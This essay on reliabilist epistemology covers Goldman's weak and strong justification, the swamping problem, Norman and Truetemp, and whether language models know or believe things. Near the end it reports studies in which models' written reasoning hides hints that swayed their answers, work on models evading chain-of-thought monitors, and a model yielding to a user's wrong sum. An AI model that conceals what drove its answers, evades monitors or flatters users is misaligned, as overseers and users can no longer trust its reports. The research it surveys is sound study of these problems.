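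The main example in Goldman's "Strong and Weak Justification" (1988) is a pre-scientific believer in astrology. People have conflicting intuitions about whether his prediction is justified, because his method is bad but, in Mattey's telling, he has never encountered the idea of an experiment or of a probability.

Goldman responded that "justified" has two meanings. Strong justification requires a reliable method. The believer must also have acquired the method in a reliable way, and nothing in his state of mind may undermine it. If he thinks his method is unreliable, or would be justified in thinking so, the belief isn't strongly justified even if the method is reliable. Strong justification also comes in degrees. Someone who adds a column of figures twice, in different ways, and accepts the total only if the answers match is more justified than someone who adds it once.

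Weak justification is for beliefs that fail this test through no fault of the believer. Goldman gave four conditions that are together enough for it:

1. The method that produced the belief is unreliable.
2. The believer doesn't think that it is unreliable.
3. The believer has no reliable way of telling that it is unreliable.
4. No process that the believer *considers* reliable would lead him to think the method unreliable if he used it.

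The fourth condition covers cases that the third misses. Suppose the astrologer also trusts an oracle, which would tell him that astrology is unreliable if he asked. The oracle is no more reliable than astrology, so he still has no reliable way of finding this out. But by his own standards he should have asked, so he doesn't meet the conditions for weak justification.

Goldman argued that a believer in astrology might not discover its unreliability just by counting how many predictions came true, because the local astrologers may explain away every failure in ways the believer can't see through. This seems reasonable for a whole culture of astrologers, but it depends heavily on what we think someone is able to find out.

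Sosa described a belief that meets the conditions for weak justification but still seems blameworthy. A man thinks he got the belief from his horoscope, and he regards horoscopes as worthless. The belief actually came from an unconscious bias that he has never heard of and couldn't detect. He has no view about whether the bias is reliable, so his belief is weakly justified under the conditions. Yet by his own account, he holds a belief based on a horoscope he doesn't trust. Repaired conditions would cover both the process the man *thinks* he used and the one he did use.

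The four conditions require only that the believer lack certain suspicions and certain ways of checking. He can meet them, and so be blameless, without having a reason for his belief. An internalist who thinks that justification requires reasons will consider the conditions too weak.

### When perception itself fails

Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer raised a harder case in 1983, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* follows through a series of reliabilist replies. A demon gives a woman exactly the experiences of an ordinary person, but nothing around her matches them. She believes she is looking at a tree when there is none. Her perception is unreliable, so a simple reliabilist has to call her beliefs unjustified, even though she has done nothing an ordinary person wouldn't do.

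In a 1986 book, Goldman tried to deal with such cases by asking whether a process would be reliable in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about this one. Two years later he gave a simpler answer, that the beliefs of someone whose senses deceive her are weakly but not strongly justified. She doesn't think that her senses deceive her, she has no reliable way of finding out, and nothing else she trusts would tell her. This answer explains why people sympathize with her, and it keeps the link between strong justification and truth. A drawback is that it puts her beliefs in the same class as the astrologer's, although many people would say that she reasons well in terrible circumstances and that he reasons badly but has a good excuse.

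Whether someone lives in an ordinary world or the demon's is a matter of luck, so strong justification is partly a matter of luck too. Goldman accepted this. Luck already affects similar judgments. If two drivers are equally reckless and only one hits a child, people hold that driver more accountable.

Goldman also assumed that anyone whose belief is strongly justified is blameless. *Riggs on Strong Justification* (Katzav 1998) reports Wayne Riggs's argument against this assumption. Riggs imagined a subtler demon who makes reliable processes look unreliable and unreliable ones look sound. A person in that world who sticks to a reliable process ignores every sign that it is worthless, which seems irresponsible even though it leads to the truth. Riggs concluded that reliability and responsibility need separate assessments. Katzav replies that if forming beliefs responsibly had no connection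 with truth, nobody could responsibly think any belief likely to be true. He adds that if nobody in the demon's world could ever detect the trick, perhaps nobody there can be responsible or irresponsible at all. The first reply shows that we can't treat responsibility and reliability as unconnected in our own case. But Riggs's argument requires only that somebody else could have one without the other, and the reply doesn't rule that out.

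### The swamping problem

The demon's victim has mostly false beliefs, so it is easy to say what she is missing. It is harder to say what is missing when an unreliable method happens to produce a true belief. Plato raised the question in the *Meno*, where he pointed out that a traveller with a true belief about the way to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way. Goldman and Olsson set out the modern version as an argument against reliabilism:

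1. Knowledge is reliably produced true belief.
2. If a belief is true, its having been reliably produced doesn't make it more valuable.
3. So knowledge is no more valuable than unreliably produced true belief.

This is called the swamping problem because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. The conclusion would be trivial for weak knowledge, which is just true belief, but it is hard to accept for strong knowledge, since most people think that knowing is better than happening to be right.

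The first premise leaves out the anti-Gettier condition. In principle, that condition could be what makes knowledge more valuable than true belief, but Goldman and Olsson thought it would be a poor result for their theory if reliability, its central idea, added no value.

Linda Zagzebski defended the second premise with an analogy to espresso. We want reliable espresso machines because we want good espresso, but a good cup is no better because a reliable machine made it. She concluded that "reliability per se has no value or disvalue". Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, suggests asking whether you would pay more for one of two identical cups because a better machine had made it.

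The espresso example supports the second premise only if taste is all that matters about coffee. The matching assumption about beliefs is veritism, the view that true belief is all that matters in inquiry, which Goldman holds. Pritchard argues that the argument is really an objection to veritism. If having good reasons is valuable only because it leads to truth, then it also adds no value to a belief that is already true. An internalist who accepts veritism therefore has the same problem as Goldman.

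Jonathan Kvanvig tried to support the second premise with a more general principle, that when one property is valuable only because of its relation to another, having both is no better than having the second alone. A beautiful painting, for example, is no better for also being likely to be beautiful. Goldman and Olsson reply that a thousand dollars plus a lottery ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning another thousand is obviously better than a thousand dollars alone, even though the chance of money is valuable only because money is. But if you own gold in a bank vault, the bank's certificate for it doesn't make you any richer. So it matters whether reliability is more like the certificate or the lottery ticket.

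### The road to Larissa

In their first reply, which they call the conditional probability solution, Goldman and Olsson treat it like the ticket. They illustrate the reply with a driver on the way to Larissa who doesn't know the route and depends on the car's navigation system. The road forks twice, and a wrong turn at either fork will make the driver late.

Suppose that two cars each have to pass two forks in the road. One car's navigator is correct 95 per cent of the time and the other's is correct 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. Each navigator's answer at the second fork is independent of its answer at the first. At the first fork, both navigators indicate a right turn, and both are correct.

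| | 95% navigator | 50% navigator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of two correct answers, before setting out | 90.25% | 25% |
| First answer, as it turned out | Correct | Correct |
| Chance of a correct answer at the second fork | 95% | 50% |

After the first fork, both drivers have the same true belief about which way to turn, and both have taken the correct road. But the first driver's chance of a true belief at the second fork is 45 percentage points higher. On the simple reliabilist account that driver knew which way to turn, and the other was merely right. Goldman and Olsson's general claim is that

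P(F | S knows p) > P(F | S merely believes p truly),

where F stands for S's having more true beliefs of a similar kind in the future. These are objective probabilities, so neither driver has to be aware of them.

The inequality depends on four facts about the world, which usually hold:

1. *Non-uniqueness.* Someone who meets a problem of a certain kind is likely to meet another like it.
2. *Cross-temporal access.* A method that someone has used once is likely to be available the next time.
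3. *Learning.* Someone who has used a method without trouble is likely to use it again.
4. *Generality.* A method that is reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in similar ones.

Olsson (2012), in *Reliabilism as Explicating Knowledge*, sets these out as a chain of four steps. The problem must come up again, the method must be available, the person must use it, and it must give the right answer. A reliable method makes only the last step more likely. If each of the first three has a 90 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of getting a new true belief in this way is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 69 per cent, with the good navigator. With the bad one it is about 36 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 45 points to 33. The gap disappears if the driver sells the car at the first fork, because the navigator won't be used again.

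Goldman and Olsson therefore accept that knowledge normally has this extra value, but not always. They compare it with money, which is good to have even though people are sometimes killed for it. Kvanvig and Riggs want an account on which knowledge always has this extra value, and this account doesn't meet that requirement.

The example is also hard to reconcile with Goldman's 1979 theory, which limited processes to the believer's nervous system. Each driver hears a voice and trusts it, so what happens in their nervous systems may be exactly the same. The difference is in the device on the dashboard, and we have to count that device as part of the method to say that only one driver knows the way.

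### What is better about the driver who knows

The extra 45 points all come from the second fork. Pritchard's main complaint is that nothing in the calculation makes the belief each driver already has at the first fork any better. A reliable coffee machine is worth having partly because of the coffee it will make tomorrow, but the swamping problem is about the value of a cup it has already made.

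Olsson (2009), in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, had already granted that the belief itself need not gain any value. He accepts both premises for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion follows. Knowing is a different state from merely being right, and that state can be more valuable even if the belief it contains is not. Markus Werning objected that the state doesn't bring about the later true beliefs, so it has no value as a means to them. Olsson agrees, but says that it has "indicator value", just as good results on a medical test are good news even though they don't make the patient healthy.

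Pritchard and Olsson disagree less than they seem to. Pritchard is right that the belief itself has not changed, but anyone would still rather be in the first car, as Olsson says. Whether Olsson's point solves the swamping problem depends on whether the question is what is good about the belief or about being the driver.

Isaac Levi questioned whether people engaged in one inquiry care about getting the truth in later ones. Olsson answers with another trip to Larissa, in which the route has three junctions and a local man offers to come along as a guide. The guide's first direction is correct, but a friend tells the traveller that it was only a lucky guess. The traveller would then think twice about taking the guide, which he would have no reason to do if he didn't already care about getting the truth at the later junctions.

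Erik Carlson raised a more troublesome objection. Suppose the 95 per cent navigator is in the car, but the driver takes the first turning on the word of a hitchhiker who is guessing. The guess is right, so the driver has a true belief, and he also has a reliable method available. Carlson asks why his prospects at the second fork should be any worse than if he had used the navigator. Olsson replies that people tend to repeat what has worked, so this driver is likely to ask the hitchhiker again.

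Olsson gives much the same answer to Joachim Horvath. Horvath considered someone who knows something because she saw it, and asked what would be different if she had been right without knowing. He argued that she would most likely have asked an unreliable acquaintance instead of looking. Her eyesight would be just as good, so she would be just as likely to form true beliefs in the future. Olsson replies that she would probably go back to the acquaintance the next time the same kind of problem came up.

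Both replies depend heavily on the learning condition. The condition is plausible for drivers and navigators, because people do keep using the same device. But someone who asks a neighbour what is happening in the street, when she could have looked out of the window, may still look for herself next time. In most such cases the extra value is probably real but often very small.

Reliable methods sometimes produce false beliefs. If the 95 per cent navigator had made one of its rare mistakes at the first fork, its chance of being right at the second would still be 95 per cent. So a reliably produced *false* belief seems to be as good a sign of future truth as knowledge is. Olsson doubts this, because a driver who ends up in a dead-end street may stop using the navigator. He adds that a true belief is valuable in itself, so one has to count the current belief as well as the later true beliefs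 it makes likely. If each true belief counts as one and the driver keeps using the navigator, the driver who knows can expect 1.95 true beliefs over the two forks, the driver who was merely right can expect 1.5, and a driver whose reliable navigator has just made a mistake can expect 0.95.

Christoph Jäger noticed that Goldman and Olsson had described the driver as having reasons to trust the navigator and deciding to rely on it again. That sounds like internalism, and it might mean that only reflective people benefit from knowing. Olsson withdrew the wording and said that an animal can reuse a way of forming beliefs without thinking about it, just as a cat uses its teeth to clean its claws. In a further account, he holds that reliably acquired true beliefs are also more likely to last, but he admits that this requires the believer to keep some record of where a belief came from.

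### Value autonomization

Goldman preferred a different reply to the swamping problem. He and Olsson deny the argument's assumption that the value of a reliable process on each occasion comes from the belief it produces then. They compare reliable processes to money. Because money regularly leads to things people enjoy, people come to value having it in general, even a banknote that stays in a drawer forever.

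Goldman and Olsson saw from an objection by Dennis Whitcomb that this isn't enough by itself. Taking aspirin is valuable because it relieves headaches, but relief after an aspirin is no better than relief without one, so the value of the aspirin doesn't add to the value of the relief. Reliability would have to acquire a value of its own, and Goldman and Olsson think this can happen. People may have first valued good motives because they lead to good actions. Now they value good motives for themselves, and think a kind act done from kindness is better than the same act done for show. Goldman and Olsson call this change value autonomization, and they suggest that reliable ways of forming beliefs have gone through it too. They admit they can't say exactly when it happens. It may take place over the history of a culture and not within one person's life.

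If they are right, this would explain why people rate knowledge above true belief even when no further true beliefs will follow, as with the driver who sells the car. It wouldn't show that people are right to do so. Pritchard points out that a miser also comes to value a means for its own sake, and is mistaken. He thinks the comparison with motives is misleading, because what is morally good is good from any point of view, whereas a true belief may be good only by the standards of inquiry. Goldman and Olsson anticipated part of this objection. They said that philosophers' evidence about value consists largely of intuitions, which psychology can help to explain. But an explanation of why people feel that knowledge is better could just as easily suggest that the feeling is a habit.

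Pritchard believes that Goldman needs neither reply. Veritism is a claim about what matters from the standpoint of inquiry, so the argument shows only that knowledge is no better than true belief from that standpoint. Knowledge can still be better for practical purposes. This seems the easiest response for a reliabilist, although the practical benefits are presumably ones like reaching Larissa on time. The conditional probability solution then becomes an account of those benefits.

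### Whether knowledge needs reliability at all

Several of Goldman's critics instead explain the value of knowledge by the credit the knower deserves. In Sosa's comparison, an archer who hits the target through skill has achieved something that one helped by a lucky gust of wind has not. Goldman and Olsson answer that credit can't fully explain the value of knowledge, because a person in a Gettier case may reason just as well as someone who knows, and so deserve as much credit, but still not know.

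Since 2015 John Turri has challenged reliabilism by arguing that an unreliable ability can produce knowledge. One of his arguments builds on the idea of achievement. A one-year-old who is learning to walk falls over most of the time, but the few steps she manages are a real achievement, and they come from her own ability to walk. If knowledge is an achievement of our ability to find out the truth, a person with a weak ability should sometimes be able to know things too. Turri also argues from inference to the best explanation, in which someone accepts whatever would best explain the evidence. He thinks that people get knowledge this way even if the best explanation they can come up with is often wrong. He calls his view abilism.

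He also complained, in a remark quoted in *Reliabilism Defended*, that philosophers usually assert "without elaboration" that knowledge requires reliability. Goldman's original lists don't settle whether it does. Perception and memory are more reliable than guesswork, but unlike guesswork they are also abilities to detect and retain truths, so an abilist can explain the lists equally well.

*Reliabilism Defended* answers both of Turri's arguments. It argues that his argument about explanation depends on an implausible way of sorting processes into types. A mechanic who hears an engine click and concludes that the battery is flat is making an inference to the best explanation. People who make such inferences about everything from illnesses to the origin of the universe may be wrong more often than right. But the mechanic may be right nine times in ten about cars that won't start, and it is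 natural to judge her by that record. The paper also denies that examples of achievements other than knowledge support Turri's conclusion. Dixon (2020) also rejects both arguments and holds that reliability is necessary for knowledge. The comparison with walking does seem weak. A toddler's step is a success however many falls come before it, and nobody else has to rely on it. But when we say that somebody knows something, we are often telling others that they can take that person's word.

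Olsson had argued for the reliability requirement in 2012, using a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that a good definition should improve on an ordinary concept as well as resemble it. Zoologists, for example, replaced the everyday idea of a fish, which used to include whales, with a narrower one because they could say more true things about it. Olsson claims the same advantage for reliably produced true belief, because someone who has it is more likely to get further true beliefs and to keep the one they have. This is a reason to use the word "knowledge" for reliably produced true belief, but it doesn't prove that the ordinary word already works that way, which Turri denies.

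The argument also leaves open how reliable a process has to be. *Reliabilism Defended* puts the minimum just above 50 per cent, so a process must produce more true beliefs than false ones. A birdwatcher might be able to identify several hundred species by their song and be right 40 per cent of the time. She is far better than chance, and when she correctly names a warbler she does it by skill. Under the 50 per cent rule, she doesn't know it is a warbler, and a companion who had seen her record would probably agree and ask to see the bird. But she is much more likely to be right about the next bird than someone who guessed "warbler" and got lucky. The driver who knows the way to Larissa had the same kind of advantage, which grows steadily with the accuracy of the method, with no jump at 50 per cent or anywhere else.

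## The view that a knower must have reasons

Internalists call a belief unjustified if the person who holds it has no reason to trust the method that produced it, even if that method is always right. By "unjustified" they mean held without reasons, so they can accept that the belief came from a reliable process. Two American philosophers, Laurence BonJour and Keith Lehrer, invented the examples that have given reliabilists the most trouble on this point.

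### Norman the clairvoyant

BonJour first used clairvoyance as a counterexample to externalism in 1980, and returned to it in a 1985 book. *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) goes through the book's examples. In each of the first four, someone with a reliable power of clairvoyance uses it to form the true belief that the President is in New York. Samantha keeps her belief despite evidence that the President is somewhere else. Casper has tested his power many times without confirming it. Maud's friends have given her a mass of evidence that no such power exists.

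A reliabilist can agree that none of these three has a justified belief. Like Jones, who ignored what his parents told him about his memory, they all have defeaters, evidence that would have led them to give up the belief if they had thought about it properly. BonJour therefore added the case of Norman, who has no evidence for or against his own clairvoyance and no other evidence about where the President is. Thinking about his evidence would not lead Norman to give up his belief, so the belief seems to be justified on Goldman's 1979 theory.

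BonJour thought Norman's belief about the President was plainly unjustified. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no grounds for believing it, and if he doesn't, he has no grounds for keeping his belief about the President. BonJour held that people have a duty to reflect critically on their beliefs, and that this rules out believing something when, as far as you know, you have no reliable way of finding it out. He compared Norman to someone who expects an action to do harm but does it anyway, and it turns out best for everyone. Few people would call that action justified.

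BonJour also asked how Norman should bet. Suppose Norman believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and has to stake money on either this belief or his clairvoyant belief about where the President is. BonJour thought it would be rational to bet on the belief about the Attorney General, even though Norman's clairvoyance never fails. If that is right, it is odd to say that Norman knows where the President is.

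David Armstrong, an early externalist, compared a reliable belief to a thermometer reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. BonJour used the comparison to argue against him. Someone who knew about Norman's power could use him as a thermometer by asking him where the President was. That person would have a reason to believe his answer, but Norman can't view himself from outside in the same way.

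BonJour also attacked Goldman's rule that a belief isn't justified if another reliable process was available that would have led the believer to give it up. In his example, Cecil, a historian, answers a question correctly by careful research. He also owns a crystal ball that is generally right about such questions, but this time it would have given the wrong answer. Goldman's rule seems to imply that Cecil's belief is unjustified because he didn't consult the ball. Whether it does depends on what counts as "available". Goldman can probably avoid the implication, since he was thinking of evidence people already have, and looking into the ball would mean collecting more.

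### Whether people must reflect on their sources

Robert Fogelin, in a reply that Hauptli quotes, denied that we have any duty of the kind BonJour described. He pointed out that most people can tell without looking when their legs are slightly apart. They do this through proprioception, the sense of the body's position, though many have never heard of it and some even believe that humans have exactly five senses, which would exclude it. Nobody considers them irrational for believing that their legs are apart. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, similarly argues that BonJour's objections rest on a very questionable idea of what makes a believer rational and responsible.

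An internalist can answer that people have had years of evidence that they are right about their legs, even if they have never thought about it, while Norman has no such record. On this view, you must have good evidence that your belief was reliably formed and be able to draw that conclusion from it. Moon, in *How to Use Cognitive Faculties You Never Knew You Had*, finds this idea in the work of Earl Conee, Richard Feldman and Matthias Steup. It is more plausible than requiring everyone to have a justified belief that their belief was reliably formed, because that requirement would apply to the second belief too, and then to a third, without end.

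Moon tests the weaker requirement on Ned, a healthy six-month-old whose eyes follow a moving ball. It seems obvious to Moon that Ned knows the ball is moving. But Ned can't form any opinion about whether his eyesight is reliable, whatever is stored in his memory. If Ned does know, even this requirement is too strong.

Moon instead thinks that Norman's belief is unjustified because he has a defeater. Any ordinary adult has a rough idea of what people can find out and how, so when the thought about the President comes to Norman, he ought to wonder how he could know it. Moon then imagines a blindfolded baby Norman who uses clairvoyance to reach for a moving ball. The baby has no opinions about what people can know, and Moon thinks that he does know where the ball is. Adding the background beliefs takes the knowledge away, as we would expect if those beliefs were the problem.

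This reply works for a realistic Norman. BonJour stipulated that his Norman has no reason to doubt that he is clairvoyant, and Moon drops that stipulation. Goldman and Alvin Plantinga had both remarked that it is hard to imagine an adult who fits it. Their point is fair, but dropping the stipulation sets BonJour's original case aside as too strange to judge rather than answering it.

Moon also has to explain why background beliefs don't always have this effect. In another of his examples, a man from the city who has never heard anything about dangerous animals sees a snake and instinctively believes that it is dangerous. He has no more idea than Norman of how he could know this, yet Moon thinks he does know it. Moon suggests that people may be built to respond to snakes without asking how they could know. Anyone who accepts this explanation has gone some way towards externalism, because the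 difference between the two men lies in how their faculties are meant to work and not in anything they can tell by reflection.

Externalists disagree about the defeater reply. Ghijsen (2016), in *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically*, argues that several other reliabilist replies fail and that this one is the most promising. Palermos (2021), in *System Reliabilism and basic beliefs*, replies that the existing versions still don't deal with Norman and don't explain how a belief that rests on no other belief can avoid being arbitrary from the believer's point of view.

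### Truetemp

Lehrer's example involves no supernatural powers. During an operation, a surgeon implants a tiny device in the head of a man called Truetemp without telling him. The device measures the temperature very accurately and causes him to have thoughts about it. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks a thermometer. At one point he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer held that Truetemp doesn't know this. Lehrer was attacking the idea that a true belief from a reliable source is enough for knowledge, while BonJour's main target was the reliabilist theory of justification.

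In the first chapter of *Theory of Knowledge*, Lehrer (1990) distinguishes possessing correct information from knowing that it is correct. Suppose you read the time from a clock that is working properly, but you have no idea whether it is. Your information is correct and comes from a reliable source, so you are not right by luck, as you would be if a stopped clock happened to show the right time. Lehrer still denies that you know the time. His test is how well you can answer the question "How do you know?" Small children, animals and telephones that store numbers all fail it.

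According to Mattey (2002), in *Externalism and the Truth Connection*, Lehrer conceded that "knowledge" can also mean merely having correct information, even from a lucky guess. That is close to Goldman's weak sense. Lehrer and Goldman disagree about what must be added to it to get the more demanding kind of knowledge.

Lehrer's test seems too strict for the pupil who has forgotten where she learned the answer "Vienna". Lehrer would reply that most people accept one or two general claims about themselves, such as that they are trustworthy in what they accept, and can use these to defend many beliefs. The pupil can defend hers by saying that she usually remembers geography correctly. Truetemp presumably trusts himself in general too, so the difference must be that the pupil has often found out that she was right about capitals, whereas Truetemp has never checked his thoughts against a thermometer.

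Moon's reply to the Norman case applies here too. Adults know that people can't normally sense the temperature to the nearest degree, so Truetemp should be suspicious of his beliefs about it. If he checked a thermometer for a week and found that he was always right, he would both lose his reason for doubt and gain a reason for trust. Both sides could then agree that he knew the temperature, and they would disagree only about the time before he checked.

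Other reliabilists accept that Truetemp's belief is justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as strongly justified in Goldman's 1988 sense, because the device is reliable. But Goldman also required the believer to have acquired the method in a reliable way, and it is unclear whether secret surgery meets that requirement.

Another reply is that people's intuitions about Truetemp are too unsteady to refute anything. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported that people were more willing to say Truetemp knew the temperature after reading about a man who guessed a coin toss than after reading about a chemist who clearly knew her subject. Later experiments with many more participants mostly failed to find this effect, so this reply is weaker than it once seemed.

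Those experiments didn't support Lehrer's verdict either. When participants read only a close variant of his case, about 61 per cent said the man knew the temperature. Only 39 per cent said so about a shorter version in which a falling rock rewires his brain. Lehrer's version explicitly describes the device as a reliable way of forming beliefs, which may have influenced the participants. Many people evidently don't share his intuition, but the answers are too divided to establish the opposite one.

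### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa grants part of each side's view by distinguishing animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. Someone has animal knowledge when a reliable process has led them to a true belief, even if they know nothing about the process. Reflective knowledge also requires them to be aware that the process is reliable. Animal knowledge is still more demanding than weak knowledge, because it excludes lucky guesses. On this view, Truetemp has animal knowledge of the temperature, "though of a peculiarly bionic sort", as Mattey puts it, but not reflective knowledge.

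Mattey thinks the dispute between internalists and externalists is sterile, because both sides claim to describe knowledge without qualification and there is no such thing. BonJour later made a similar point from the internalist side. In a passage that The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour* reproduces, he allows that externalists may have a conception of knowledge, but insists that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion".

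The distinction helps explain why reflective knowledge is worth having, although it doesn't settle what Norman should believe. Suppose Truetemp's device starts to read ten degrees too high. He will go on believing its readings. Someone who knew about the device, and why it had been accurate, could notice the fault and stop relying on it.

Externalists can still account for reflection. Mattey points out that weighing evidence is itself a process, and that one could say it yields knowledge because it usually leads to the truth. On this view, a person who reflects is using a second reliable process to check the first. Internalists have to hold that having a reason involves more than this.

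### Hila's argument about language models

Hila (2024) applies Sosa's distinction to machines in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*. Hila holds that the highest kind of knowledge requires understanding the grounds for what you believe. To know a theorem in this way, you must follow its proof. But nobody has time to follow every proof, so people divide the work. Engineers rely on equations that others established, and commuters rely on the engineers when they cross a bridge. Hila thinks a society's beliefs can be justified in this way, provided people understand their own part of the work and keep checking whether their sources deserve trust.

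The argument about language models then has five steps:

1. Models learn from text in which people have recorded what they worked out and checked.
2. Models pass much of this on reliably, so they have something like animal knowledge.
3. They have no access to the reasons why it is well founded, and can't test it against the world.
4. The reflective grounds for a model's answers therefore lie with the people who established them.
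5. People who accept the answers instead of working things out have less justification for their own beliefs. If enough people do this, fewer of them will understand any given subject, and later models will have worse text to learn from.

The second step depends on how reliable training is, which has to be measured. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reject this step outright because they deny that models form beliefs. They still share Hila's worry about users. They use "Epistemia" for a situation in which fluent answers make people feel they know something without having judged it, and they think better answers make it easier to skip that judgment.

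The third and fourth steps have held up less well. Many systems can now look things up and run programs to test an idea, and some have found new mathematical proofs. Hila expected that a model's discoveries would count as knowledge only after people had explained them. But a proof already contains its reasons, and a mathematician can go through it. The grounds here don't come from earlier authors, although people may still be the only ones who understand them in Hila's sense.

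The last step is a prediction, and Hila offers no measurements for it. Relying on a model doesn't by itself make anyone worse off than a commuter who crosses a bridge and understands nothing about girders. The problem arises when the engineer also stops understanding them, because then nobody has the reasons. Hila accepts that this may have a natural limit, since people would have a new incentive to think for themselves if reliable information became scarce.

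Hila also considers whether better methods of explaining how models work internally would solve the problem. They would help people evaluate a model's answers, but they would not give the model reasons of its own. BonJour makes the same point about the observer who uses Norman as a thermometer.

### How far a model resembles Truetemp

A language model giving a closed-book answer resembles Truetemp in several ways. Other people gave it the disposition to answer as it does, its answers on many subjects are accurate, and it has no record of where any of them came from.

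But in one respect, Truetemp is better connected to the facts than a model is. His device responds to the current temperature, so his thoughts change when the room warms up. A model's learned belief that Vienna is the capital of Austria came from text, and it would stay the same if Austria moved its capital to Graz tomorrow.

Truetemp also had beliefs about himself before the operation, and the temperature thoughts don't fit with them. A language model has no settled views about what it can know before pretraining gives it facts about capitals, so it is more like Moon's blindfolded baby than like the adult Norman. But the training text includes a good deal about language models' tendency to make things up. A model that treats this as true has something like Norman's defeater, at least for obscure questions, though it hardly has a reason to doubt that Vienna is the capital of Austria.

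Unlike Truetemp, whose thoughts simply appear, a model can use one learned belief to arrive at another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model represented Texas internally before it produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the answer depended on an intermediate step that would be a good reason for it. An internalist would also ask whether the model can recognize that step as its reason.

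### Reasons that models give when asked

Truetemp could not explain how he knew the temperature, but a language model can nearly always produce an explanation, and often a good one. The same team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and found that it used two parallel processes, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one. That method gives a good reason to believe that the sum is 95, but the model didn't use it to reach the answer.

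Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also reveals what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and looked at cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

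In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions without planting hints. One question might ask whether X is bigger than Y, and the other whether Y is bigger than X. They looked for pairs where a model consistently answered "yes" to both or "no" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

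The same Claude model looks very bad in one experiment and very good in the other. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which an influence they had planted worked. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions, and a model can leave out an influence without contradicting itself. All of these models are old now, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

How much the written reasoning contributes also depends on the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model needs to reach an answer from reasoning that merely rationalizes one. If a hint gives away the right option, a model can follow it without writing anything down. If a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, those steps tend to appear in the text because the model has to use them. A model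 asked for the capital of Austria has nothing to work out, so a paragraph of reasoning about Vienna is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

If a system searches the web before it answers, the user can open the page it cites and check whether the page supports the claim. If it does, the user has a reason to believe the claim, whatever happened inside the model. This doesn't show that the page produced the answer, because a model that had already learned the belief could have picked a page to match. A better test would be to replace the page with one that names a different city and see whether the answer changes.

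Some internalists allow the reason to come after the belief. Mattey recounts Lehrer's example of a doctor who believes, out of racial prejudice, that members of a certain race are prone to a certain disease. In his medical training he later finds good evidence that they are. He still believes it because of his prejudice, but Lehrer thinks he now knows it, because he has the evidence and understands how to use it to answer objections. Goldman would say that a belief sustained only by prejudice remains unjustified.

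For Goldman, whether the answer to 36 plus 59 is justified depends on how reliable the two hidden processes are, not on the schoolbook explanation. On Lehrer's view, the explanation can count even though it played no part in producing the sum, but only if the model can use it to defend the sum. A model that recites the rule for carrying and then agrees with the next user who insists on 85 doesn't meet that condition.

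## Whether language models hold beliefs at all

A model that says 36 plus 59 is 95, and then agrees with a user who insists on 85, may never have had a belief about the sum. Both of Goldman's kinds of knowledge require belief, so a model without beliefs has neither, however often it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle that you can only know what you believe "only slightly more controversial" than the principle that you can only know what is true. Radford, who described Albert and his history quiz, rejects the belief principle. A model must also have beliefs before we can ask whether they are unjustified, either because no reliable process produced them or because the model holds them without reasons.

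### Having information without believing it

Goldman describes weak knowledge as possessing the information that p, but possessing information isn't enough for belief. Le Morvan gives the example of a network server, which can store a fact and make it available to anyone with a web browser without believing it. Le Morvan says that believing something takes a fairly strong degree of conviction, which storing it doesn't require. A language model obviously contains the information that Vienna is the capital of Austria, since people can get it out, but that doesn't show that the model believes it.

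Goldman stipulated that "possession", as he used the word, implies belief, so he can say that the server doesn't possess the information. But then his phrase doesn't help with language models, because we would have to know whether a model believes something before we could say whether it possesses the information.

A person's belief affects what else she thinks, and it responds to evidence. A pupil who came to think that the capital of Austria was Graz would expect to find the parliament there, and she would change her mind if she saw a current atlas. A web server has nothing with these two features. If somebody edits one of its pages to say that the capital is Graz, the server will deliver that page and still deliver a hundred others that put the Austrian government in Vienna. Much of the argument about language models is over whether they have anything with these two features.

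### Shanahan's text predictor

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan published an influential early denial that language models hold beliefs, *Talking About Large Language Models*, at the end of 2022. Shanahan (2022) imagined that Alice asks her friend Bob, and then a chatbot, which country is to the south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. Shanahan did not object to Alice's saying casually that both knew, since people also say that a phone thinks it is in the car park. He asked whether "knew" means the same thing in the two cases.

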